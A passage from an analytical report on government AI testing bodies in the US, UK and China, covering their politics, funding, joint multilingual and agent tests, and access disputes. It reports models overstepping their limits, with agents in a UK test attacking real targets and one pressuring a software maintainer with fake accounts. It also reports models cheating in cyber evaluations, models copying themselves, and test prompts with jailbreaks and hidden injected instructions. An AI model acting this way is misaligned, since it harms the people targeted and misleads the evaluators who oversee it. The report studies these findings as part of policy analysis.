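Other estimates also put China behind, but by differing amounts. The technology site The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It compared CAISI's chart, which showed the American lead growing, with an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis, which showed the lead staying roughly constant. CAISI's next report gives the critics some support, because the lag it found for GLM-5.2 was two months shorter than V4's. But two models from different companies aren't enough to establish a trend, and The Decoder's comparison doesn't refute the eight-month estimate for V4.

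An outside test of political bias also produced more mixed results than the official one. For the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions in several languages (*How pro-China are Chinese models?*). Some of the Chinese models readily criticised the Chinese government. GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed the evidence. Ozerov defines a pro-China lean partly from a "Western liberal-democratic perspective", so a Chinese reader may not accept this scale either.

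Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, focuses more on what Washington does with such findings. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), she argues that Washington need not ban Chinese models openly, because security advisories, procurement rules and public pressure could have the same effect by making them too risky for American firms. The worry is reasonable, since CAISI's parent department also runs export controls. Cai does not argue that CAISI's measurements are wrong. She says that Chinese models still trail, and notes that Moonshot's own technical report admits this about K3. She therefore accepts the direction of CAISI's main finding, but because she relies on Moonshot for it, her agreement is weaker evidence of CAISI's credibility than if she had cited CAISI.

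Moonshot and Z.ai can learn from these reports which of their safeguards failed, and they can reproduce the failures found on public benchmarks. CAISI has withheld its private tests and the details of its attacks, and there is no public evidence that it warned either company first or received anything in return. Publication lets rivals share information in only one direction, but that is more than most of the inspectors and seismologists achieved without a treaty.

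### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence requirement. The order doesn't mention CAISI. The agencies must consult the head of NIST, among other officials, when they design the process, but Commerce is not among those listed for consultation about individual decisions.

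The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, provides no new money, and doesn't cover developers that decline to take part. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with nobody outside to catch its errors. She proposes federally funded research centres as assessors because they don't depend on developers for money. The government has a good reason to classify some of this work, since a precise account of what a model can attack is useful to attackers. But people abroad and most of Congress can't learn anything from a secret benchmark.

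A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much of the work the public sees. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments still appeared in July.

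Both of those are about Chinese models, but they are weaker evidence than they seem that the White House silenced CAISI on American models and let it go on criticising Chinese ones. In 2024 the institute had also published tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but its published assessments had concentrated on China since September 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before the June order. The GLM-5.2 report also includes cyber scores for American models, including Anthropic's powerful Mythos Preview, so officials weren't hiding how capable these were. The public no longer gets separate reports that examine an American model's weaknesses at length.

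The May report on DeepSeek V4 had already omitted results on party narratives, although the Action Plan included a specific request for them and they reliably embarrassed China. A government that wanted propaganda would have kept them. The US had summits with China coming up that autumn and might have dropped the results to ease relations, which would also be diplomacy. Or CAISI may have been short of staff. No public document supports either explanation.

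By November the pause seemed permanent. The Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If the pause was meant to last until agencies had carried out the executive order, that reason weakened when the White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not released the framework either.

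### Changes at the top

CAISI had little power to resist. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead it, and removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without saying why. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

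CAISI's annual appropriation is $10 million, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer also counts part of a government loan, which brings CAISI's funding this year to about $15 million, and reports that the British body has almost six times as much. On either figure, CAISI has to choose its projects carefully, so a president who wants reports on Chinese models can displace other work without ordering anyone to change a result.

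Closeness to the government did not guarantee influence either. In June, the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. CAISI had apparently tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among advisers with access to the president.

On 29 September the president ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and "super intelligence" soon entered the institute's name. The change of management was more important. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber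 director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics quoted in that story fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official made a similar argument to The Information, blaming poor coordination with Commerce. That argument is quite plausible after the events of June, since a report that reaches the president before he decides is more useful than a better one that nobody reads. But an informal reporting line leaves no record. If the next assessment favours an American company or is harsh on a Chinese one, readers won't be able to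 tell whether anyone asked for changes, and even honest testers will lose credibility.

The doubts about CAISI are about what it chose, or was allowed, to test and publish. So far nobody has shown that it published a wrong score under pressure. This fits the theory that advisers report what they learn but are selective about what they find out.

### What Congress does with the reports

Members of Congress are the ratifiers most likely to read CAISI's work, and they use it selectively. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let CAISI publish. Budd (2026) praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". He cited the V4 evaluation but didn't mention its finding that the Chinese model was cheaper.

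On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its sudden restrictions on American models (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They asked which agencies judge the risks, what role CAISI plays, whether independent experts can take part, and how a company can challenge a decision. They worried that unpredictable treatment of American models would push customers towards Chinese ones.

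Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, demanded an explanation for the changes of director and the missing results on propaganda. Khanna (2026) quoted the finding that K3's safeguards had not prevented offensive cyber work, and added an estimate that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind. He left out the finding that K3 performed well below the best American models. Budd and Khanna each cited only the CAISI findings that supported his argument, but both wanted CAISI to publish more.

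Testing Chinese models is probably the best political case for the dual role. When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained about regulation in the name of national security, as quoted by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. An administration with that attitude might well have closed a body devoted purely to AI safety. Measuring China gave CAISI a purpose that Republicans could defend, and the work also produced methods, such as its ability scale, that apply equally to American models. The protection was limited, since Budd's letter did not get the reports restored.

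### Writing CAISI into law

No statute sets out CAISI's duties, so a commerce secretary can rename it, replace its head or reassign its work without asking Congress. Transformer describes two proposals to change that. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would give the institute a legal basis and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that budget rules then allowed. It would also commission a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million and make CAISI a separate office within Commerce. CAISI would license private organisations to audit AI models, and leading developers would have to hire one but would not have to follow its advice. Disagreement over limits on state AI laws had nearly stopped that bill by July, but its sponsors hoped to pass parts of it separately.

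The smaller bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and perhaps easier to recruit for, but it would do less for its independence. A president could still dismiss the director and withhold a report unless the law said otherwise, and $20 million is well below what Britain spends. The larger bill's auditors would add a second source of findings, which would make it harder for any one body to slant the results, but auditors paid by the companies they examine would have their own conflict of interest.

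Some legislators have discussed moving CAISI to another department. Commerce exists to promote American business, which conflicts with finding fault in American products. The State Department has experts in diplomacy, but putting testers in a foreign ministry would give foreign readers a good reason to distrust their reports. The Energy Department looks more promising, though CAISI would still answer to the same president there. The department has supercomputers, experience with secrets and the nuclear weapons laboratories, whose scientists gave the Senate awkward but accurate testimony about Soviet tests in the 1980s.

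CAISI's place in government probably matters less than what the law requires it to publish. Congress could require it to run the same tests, with the same effort, on leading American and Chinese models and to release both sets of scores by a fixed date. An official who withheld a dangerous detail would have to state in writing that something was missing and why. A director with a fixed term could then refuse an informal request from the White House without expecting to be fired immediately.

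## Britain's institute and the allied network's joint tests

If any AI safety institute can do both diplomacy and technical evaluation well, it is probably Britain's. UK AISI has several times CAISI's budget and often tests American models before their release. It also grew out of a summit, belongs to the prime minister's department, and leads much of the allied network's testing. Its weakness is that American companies own most of the models it needs. In September 2026, the White House asked two of those companies to withhold new models from it.

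### From a summit to the prime minister's office

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a review of research on AI risks, and UK AISI became its secretariat. UK AISI published the interim version on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the review, which is now called the International AI Safety Report. About thirty governments, including China's, nominated experts to advise the authors, but the authors had the final say. Governments therefore could not delete a politically awkward chart, as they had done with the IPCC's summary in Berlin.

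The secretariat gives Britain influence as an organiser but little control over the findings. Because the report reviews published research, Chinese experts probably learned few facts from it that they couldn't have found elsewhere. But they got to comment on the same account of the evidence as American experts, an opportunity they haven't had in the network's tests.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, had attacked excessive regulation. Many observers took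 the new name as a gesture to Washington.

The institute's work changed less than its name. UK AISI had been tracking models' cyber abilities since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Seven months after the Munich announcement, it published a study of whether chatbots misinform voters, a topic not obviously related to security.

In November 2024 Kyle had also promised a law to make the institute an arm's-length body, with more freedom from ministers. The institute has instead moved closer to ministers. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished the technology department and put the institute in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had advised Rishi Sunak on AI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who oversees the institute, also argues Britain's case on AI abroad.

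In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee was also concerned that some developers had not let the institute test models before release, and it asked the government to name any that refused. Money doesn't solve this problem, even for an institute that Bloomberg describes as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

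### The public testing record

In late 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In 2026, UK AISI published results on the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its testers have also reportedly found flaws that could have helped people make biological weapons, which the developer fixed before launch. This is the clearest benefit of early access, since a university testing the public version would have found the same flaws only after launch.

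The institute has corrected itself in public. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model can finish on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. The early estimates therefore made AI look less dangerous than it was, which is the opposite of what a government promoting AI safety abroad would want.

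These trends are less reliable than they look. UK AISI later showed that giving agents more computing power changes how capable they seem and how fast the frontier appears to move. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which could inflate some of its scores.

In July 2026 the institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This provided a rough check on CAISI's work, which had put GLM-5.2's cyber lag at four months. Readers in Beijing may discount the agreement because the two institutes are close allies, but UK AISI has no mandate to promote American models.

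UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in the institute's own testing. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Testers had run one cyber challenge 122 times on several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm.

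UK AISI disclosed all this within a week. An organisation that cared mainly about its image would have been tempted to keep quiet, although the software maintainer might have disclosed the incident first. The incident also shows that government testers can make serious mistakes without political pressure.

### Did diplomacy change any findings?

No public evidence shows that ministers altered or suppressed a British result, and the institute's publications in autumn 2026 suggest it had some freedom. On 24 September Politico reported the White House's request to withhold models. Four days later UK AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than the company's earlier models had. On 23 October, less than two weeks after newspapers reported that Britain had regained its access, UK AISI (2026) published an investigation into why Mythos 5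 had misbehaved. Both reports were awkward for companies whose goodwill the institute needed. But Anthropic had analysed the Mythos 5 incident itself, so the second report probably did not surprise it.

These reports are not conclusive, because a determined critic could attribute either a mild report or a harsh one to diplomacy. Britain wants access to American models, which gives it a reason to go easy on the companies. It also wants common international safety standards, which Burnham has promised to pursue during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*), and alarming results about American models help it argue for them.

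The influence of diplomacy is easier to see in the publication dates. UK AISI published its first technical test results on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit. Its joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 19 November, the day before the network's first meeting began in San Francisco. On 12 October 2026 it published a paper on the technical practices AI companies most urgently need, the day Narayan was due to say in a speech that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Publishing before a meeting is a normal way to get attention and doesn't make a result wrong, but testers working to a summit's deadline may have to leave out work that isn't ready.

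Up to late October 2026, UK AISI's blog listed several posts devoted to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models but none devoted to a Gemini model. This gap most needs explaining, given that Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 in 2025 and the institute signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind that December. Posts that compare several systems may include Google's models, and Google may have asked for confidentiality. But Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is the closest thing Britain has to a national champion in AI, even though an American company owns it. If ministers wanted to protect any company, Google DeepMind would probably be the first candidate. Publishing Gemini's scores on the tests used on GPT-5.5 would remove much of the doubt.

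### Three joint tests in eight months

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The table lists the models used in the general or multilingual tests. The second and third exercises also had a separate cybersecurity part, which Britain led.

| Exercise | Models | What they tested | Languages | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks | 14 on one benchmark | United States, Britain, Singapore |
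| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards across languages; cybersecurity | 10 | Singapore, Japan, Britain |
| July 2025 | One closed and one open-weight model, unnamed | Agents' handling of fraud and private data; cybersecurity | 9 | Singapore, Britain |

In the first exercise, a pilot, the American institute tested Meta's Llama in 14 languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

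For the second test, members translated about 700 English prompts into nine other languages. Some were requests for help with crimes, plagiarism or invasions of privacy, and 251 were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran the prompts through both models. Another model then rated whether each answer was acceptable, and human reviewers checked the ratings and overruled those they disagreed with.

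*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, with results within about 10–15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In languages including Malay and Kiswahili, models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. Literal translation also caused problems, such as references to Japanese media figures that made little sense in a test of Telugu.

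The automatic judge was also unreliable. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that it disagreed with human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% of the time in Japanese. Without human checks, an apparent ten-point gap between Japanese and English safeguards could have come entirely from the judge. This finding is useful to any institute that tests foreign models in foreign languages, as CAISI does when it questions Chinese models in Chinese.

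The exercise was limited because most of the results came from a single run and most languages had few reviewers. The report names the two models but doesn't say which got which scores. This kept attention on the methods and spared the members an argument, since one model came from a French company and the other from Google. The report gives both models' size as 20 to 30 billion parameters, but the open-weight version of Mistral Large, the French model, had 123 billion. Either the name or the size appears to be wrong, and anyone who wanted to repeat the test would have to ask which one.

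The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks of sensitive information. Some were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger, or a batch of tweets to post, one of which contained a password. An agent passed if it noticed the danger and dealt with it sensibly. Refusing an innocent task outright counted as a failure.

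The agents used simulated tools, so an agent that fell for a trap did no damage. This made the test less realistic but much safer than the one UK AISI ran on the open internet a year later.

This time two models acted as judges. According to Adan and colleagues, their verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge, and the results were usually worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The highest rate was not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Seah and colleagues note that the developer of one judge claimed support only for English, which may explain some of the disagreement.

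### Who ran the models

The number of opinions behind a report carrying nine governments' names depends on how many of them ran the test. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to code every member's role in every exercise, 29 roles in all. Singapore and Britain led and ran models in all three exercises. The United States did so in the first, contributed a little to the second, and did not take part in the third. In each exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

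Kenya's role in the joint tests grew, but it did not gain control over them. In the second exercise its staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third they also wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran those tasks on its own software and scored them by its own rules. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design without leading, and Kenya's was the only one of them with no record of running a model. If its staff thought the scoring was wrong in Kiswahili, they had no documented way to rerun the test.

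Poverty doesn't fully explain why some members had no record of running a model, because Canada had none either. Canada could surely have run an open-weight model, but may have preferred to leave that to Singapore. The researchers acknowledge that the documents can't show whether members chose their roles, and that reports written by the leaders may understate what others did.

Even so, the division of labour affects how much the results should persuade an outsider. If Singapore made a mistake in its software, eight co-signatories who worked from its output would probably repeat the mistake, so independent runs are stronger evidence than signatures. Australia and Japan ran some of the tests in the second exercise themselves, and in the third, Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests or variations of them.

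### Better methods, or a display of membership?

The exercises improved the members' methods. After the second, the organisers added another judge, translated its instructions into the language of the task, and asked reviewers to record more about each answer, including whether the agent had invented details. They also learned practical lessons that are hard to discover alone, such as which parts of a software tool to translate. The improvements were modest, and the organisers did not rerun the same tasks under the old and new methods to measure how much the changes helped.

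Some of the participation was also for show. The European Union is listed as a participant in the second exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no credited authors from the EU and little recorded work. A government can use such a listing to show, with very little effort, that it takes AI safety seriously.

The network took its present name in late 2025, and Adan and colleagues found no joint testing exercise published after that. It has kept meeting, in San Diego and then in Seoul, and has published guidance on good practice. The United States hosted the San Diego meeting even though it had left the joint tests. The United States has also tested with Britain alone, for example when the two countries' institutes assessed Kimi K3.

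The lack of new exercises is a loss, because members can agree on guidance without discovering that their scores differ. The Cold War seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts learned most from global tests that went partly wrong. The network may have stopped for practical reasons, such as the staff time needed to translate thousands of prompts, or it may be preparing an exercise it has not announced. But American interest in joint testing had faded by July 2025, a month after CAISI dropped "safety" from its name.

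### What allies can tell each other

Even close allies have reasons to keep some results to themselves. Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (March 2025) proposes that the two institutes ask two questions about each type of information: whether it might contain a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the paper recommends sharing the information with the network. If either is yes, it recommends withholding the information for now or sharing it only with a trusted ally. It leaves uncertain cases to individual judgment.

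| Type of information | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | Share by default |
| Early research, risk forecasts, detailed test methods, test results once a model is public | Decide case by case |
| Test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, model weights and other trade secrets | Withhold from the network, perhaps share with one ally |

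Sharing has benefits beyond goodwill. If institutes agree on standards, companies have less reason to move to the country with the weakest ones and can spend less time satisfying different testers. Smaller institutes can also take on some of the work. But a company that sees its secrets circulate among ten governments may stop cooperating with any of them, and detailed test methods could help criminals. Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could leave every institute with the same methods and the same blind spots.

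The proposal fits fairly well with what the network has done. UK AISI gives away its testing software, and the first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so no company had to trust ten governments with confidential information.

Its main drawback is that the most useful information is the hardest to share. An institute that hears about a dangerous ability before release can warn its hospitals and banks. After release, attackers may already have the model. Thurnherr suggests that less detailed incident reports might be shareable. A similar compromise might be an early warning that leaves out the method and the company's secrets.

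Thurnherr assumed that Britain and the United States would both have early access and would decide together what to tell the rest. This was reasonable in early 2025, because the two institutes had agreed in April 2024 to share research and access to models, and had already tested two unreleased models together. Thurnherr warned that either country might lose its advantage, and Britain lost its advantage eighteen months later.

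### Britain loses its access and gets it back

The first interruption came in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of its powerful Mythos model with extra safeguards. After reports that users could get around the safeguards, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to the model, and gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that the risks were no different from those of models already on sale.

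Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* explains that the order also covered Mythos 5 and applied to allied governments, many of which were already using Mythos for cybersecurity work. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* argues that the order undermined the administration's plan to export American AI by giving other countries a reason to build their own. The order can't have applied to Britain for long, since UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July.

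A second interruption followed in September. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British until the US government had tested them. An official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and gave another reason: "Because they're American companies." Stan notes that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

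A country can reasonably want to repair its own systems first, but Britain has hospitals and power stations too, and its testers could have helped find problems sooner. The July incident may have made Washington more nervous about British testing, though the official did not give it as a reason.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed the request. Butcher repeats the newspaper's account that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal behind the scenes. Neither President Trump's representatives nor the two companies had confirmed the report when Reuters asked, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If the account is right, it is the best example of the dual role helping a technical institute, since a university laboratory has no minister to lobby the White House for it. But the institute would then owe its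 access partly to a political favour, and the people who granted it may expect something in return.

It is still unclear whether the unpublished American framework for testing models limits foreign access. Executive Order 14409 lets developers share a new model with "trusted partners" after the government has seen it. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond. On 13 October, two days after the reported reversal, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

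What the framework permits may matter less than it seems. The White House got its way in September by asking, the Commerce Department used export controls in June, and either could do so again. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes these decisions as moving out of open politics and into national security, with no consistent standard. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such unpredictability makes international cooperation harder. That seems especially true of joint tests, which are hard to plan when a partner may lose access to the model halfway through. A published rule that gave Britain access two weeks after the Americans would be more useful than earlier access that might be withdrawn.

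### Should the network admit China?

China signed the Bletchley declaration, but the network has no Chinese member. The case for admitting one is partly technical. The second and third exercises tested models in Mandarin, and the second also included Cantonese, but no institute from mainland China checked the translations or the scoring. Chinese companies make some of the best open-weight models, and members will have to evaluate these whether or not Beijing takes part. Chinese testers could also point out where an allied test put their country's models at a disadvantage, which would make the results harder for Beijing to dismiss.

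Security is the most common objection to including China, but it is weak for some of the network's work. A Chinese laboratory could have downloaded every model used in the first exercise and in the multilingual part of the second. The objection is much stronger for detailed attack methods and for any closed model. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, told the *Guardian* that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping China out protects those models less than members might hope. Even so, the risk of theft is no reason to give a rival the best techniques for misusing a model.

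The other members' reactions would be a more serious problem. The Americans have already lost interest in joint tests and might leave the network, which would then lose some of its best access to closed models. Others might attend but stop saying anything useful. The network's guidance would also need China's agreement, and the IPCC's experience suggests that passages about comparing countries would be cut first. Chatham House similarly thinks that global AI rules cannot work without the United States, and that the country's race with China makes them harder to agree on.

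The drawbacks of full membership would therefore probably outweigh its benefits at present. A single trial exercise would have fewer drawbacks. Chinese and allied testers could take a few open-weight models, including a Chinese one such as GLM-5.2, run the same harmless tasks separately and compare their scores. They would reveal no secrets, and they could learn something about their methods from any differences in the scores. Singapore would be the obvious host, since it has helped to lead all three exercises and is on good terms with both Washington and Beijing.

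## China's safety association and the US–China talks

Any joint test with China would need a Chinese partner. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, does not test models. Other Chinese organisations do, but they have no known part in the government talks on AI. Treasury and trade officials have led those talks since they resumed in 2026.

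### An association without a laboratory

The association debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, traces its origins and describes it as a coalition of existing institutions. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of the two, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection with AI. It may be there to handle administration or to represent industry among the safety experts.

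As of June 2025 the association had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its listed address and phone number were at Tsinghua. Its legal status was also unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced the association in Paris, said it had government support. Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry had given that support, but thought it might have been the state's economic planning agency.

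During 2024, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become China's institute, and several websites appeared that claimed to represent one. A loose coalition let the government avoid choosing one group over the others. Canada, France and India also assembled their institutes from existing organisations, so the structure alone does not show that the Chinese body is only for display.

### Built to speak to foreigners?

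Singer and colleagues conclude that the association's main job is to represent China abroad, and most of the evidence supports them. Its website was only in English. Its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the allied network initially left China out, and interprets the association as a bid for a seat.

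The statement that the association presented in Paris has English and Chinese versions, which differ slightly. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version proposes only to give warnings about such systems. The difference may be deliberate, because foreigners could later ask China to respect a threshold. It may also be the result of loose translation, since both versions call for scientific agreement on red lines.

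The association's experts have raised their concerns inside China too. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if nobody acted. Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, chaired a government advisory body that in 2021 called for AI to remain under human control. The Communist Party's leaders have since moved in the same direction. At a study session on AI in April 2025, the Politburo called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems.

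Singer and colleagues suggest that the association's experts may be influencing those leaders. This is the strongest argument for a body that mixes science and diplomacy, because the government's wish to be heard abroad gave worried scientists a platform they would otherwise have lacked. But the party had already made supervising AI safety a goal in July 2024, seven months before the association appeared, so the association can't have prompted that decision, although its experts may have contributed to it.

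If China's safety association was meant to talk to foreigners, it also seems to have missed the most important talks. It had a chance to meet foreign counterparts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* But when the American and Chinese governments announced an AI dialogue a year later, neither government mentioned the association.

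Because the association does no testing, it cannot publish biased test results, but it can still make technical arguments that suit its government. In a newspaper article about the association, Fu argued that open-source models have a safety advantage over the closed models of leading Western companies, because outsiders can find faults in open models more easily. She admitted that open models may be easier to misuse. Her argument has some merit, but it was also convenient for China, since many of the best open models are Chinese. A body with its own testers could have tried to measure whether people find and fix faults sooner in open models.

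### Who tests models in China

Several of the association's members had done substantial testing before it existed. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, tests models, as do Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy. Some of their tests check for answers that the government considers harmful to China's image. Others resemble British and American tests, such as checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found that the quality of this work was sometimes hard to judge. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also runs a safety institute for the city of Beijing that appears to test Chinese models.

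Some Chinese tests cover American models. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models software tools and told them to copy themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in nine out of ten. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because copying files on an undefended computer is much easier than escaping from a company's servers. But the Chinese model succeeded more often, and a team trying to portray American AI as the greater danger probably would not have published that. Other researchers can download both models and repeat the test.

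Shanghai AI Laboratory published a broader assessment in July 2025, based on a framework it had written with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The assessment covered Chinese models as well as those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and placed each in a green, yellow or red zone for risks such as cyberattacks and deception. No model reached the red zone. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. That November, Concordia launched a website that tracks the risks of about fifty models from Chinese, American and European developers.

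These results have two weaknesses. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy build models themselves, so they are partly evaluating their competitors' models. They also have worse access to closed American models than UK AISI does. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, and a tester who reaches the public version will still face its refusals. A Chinese test could therefore make a closed American model look safer than it is, which would not help Beijing.

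The US and China already publish tests of each other's models, as CAISI does in its reports on Chinese ones. But they don't exchange data or explain their failures to each other, and official talks might help with that.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the meeting produced no joint statement. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment.

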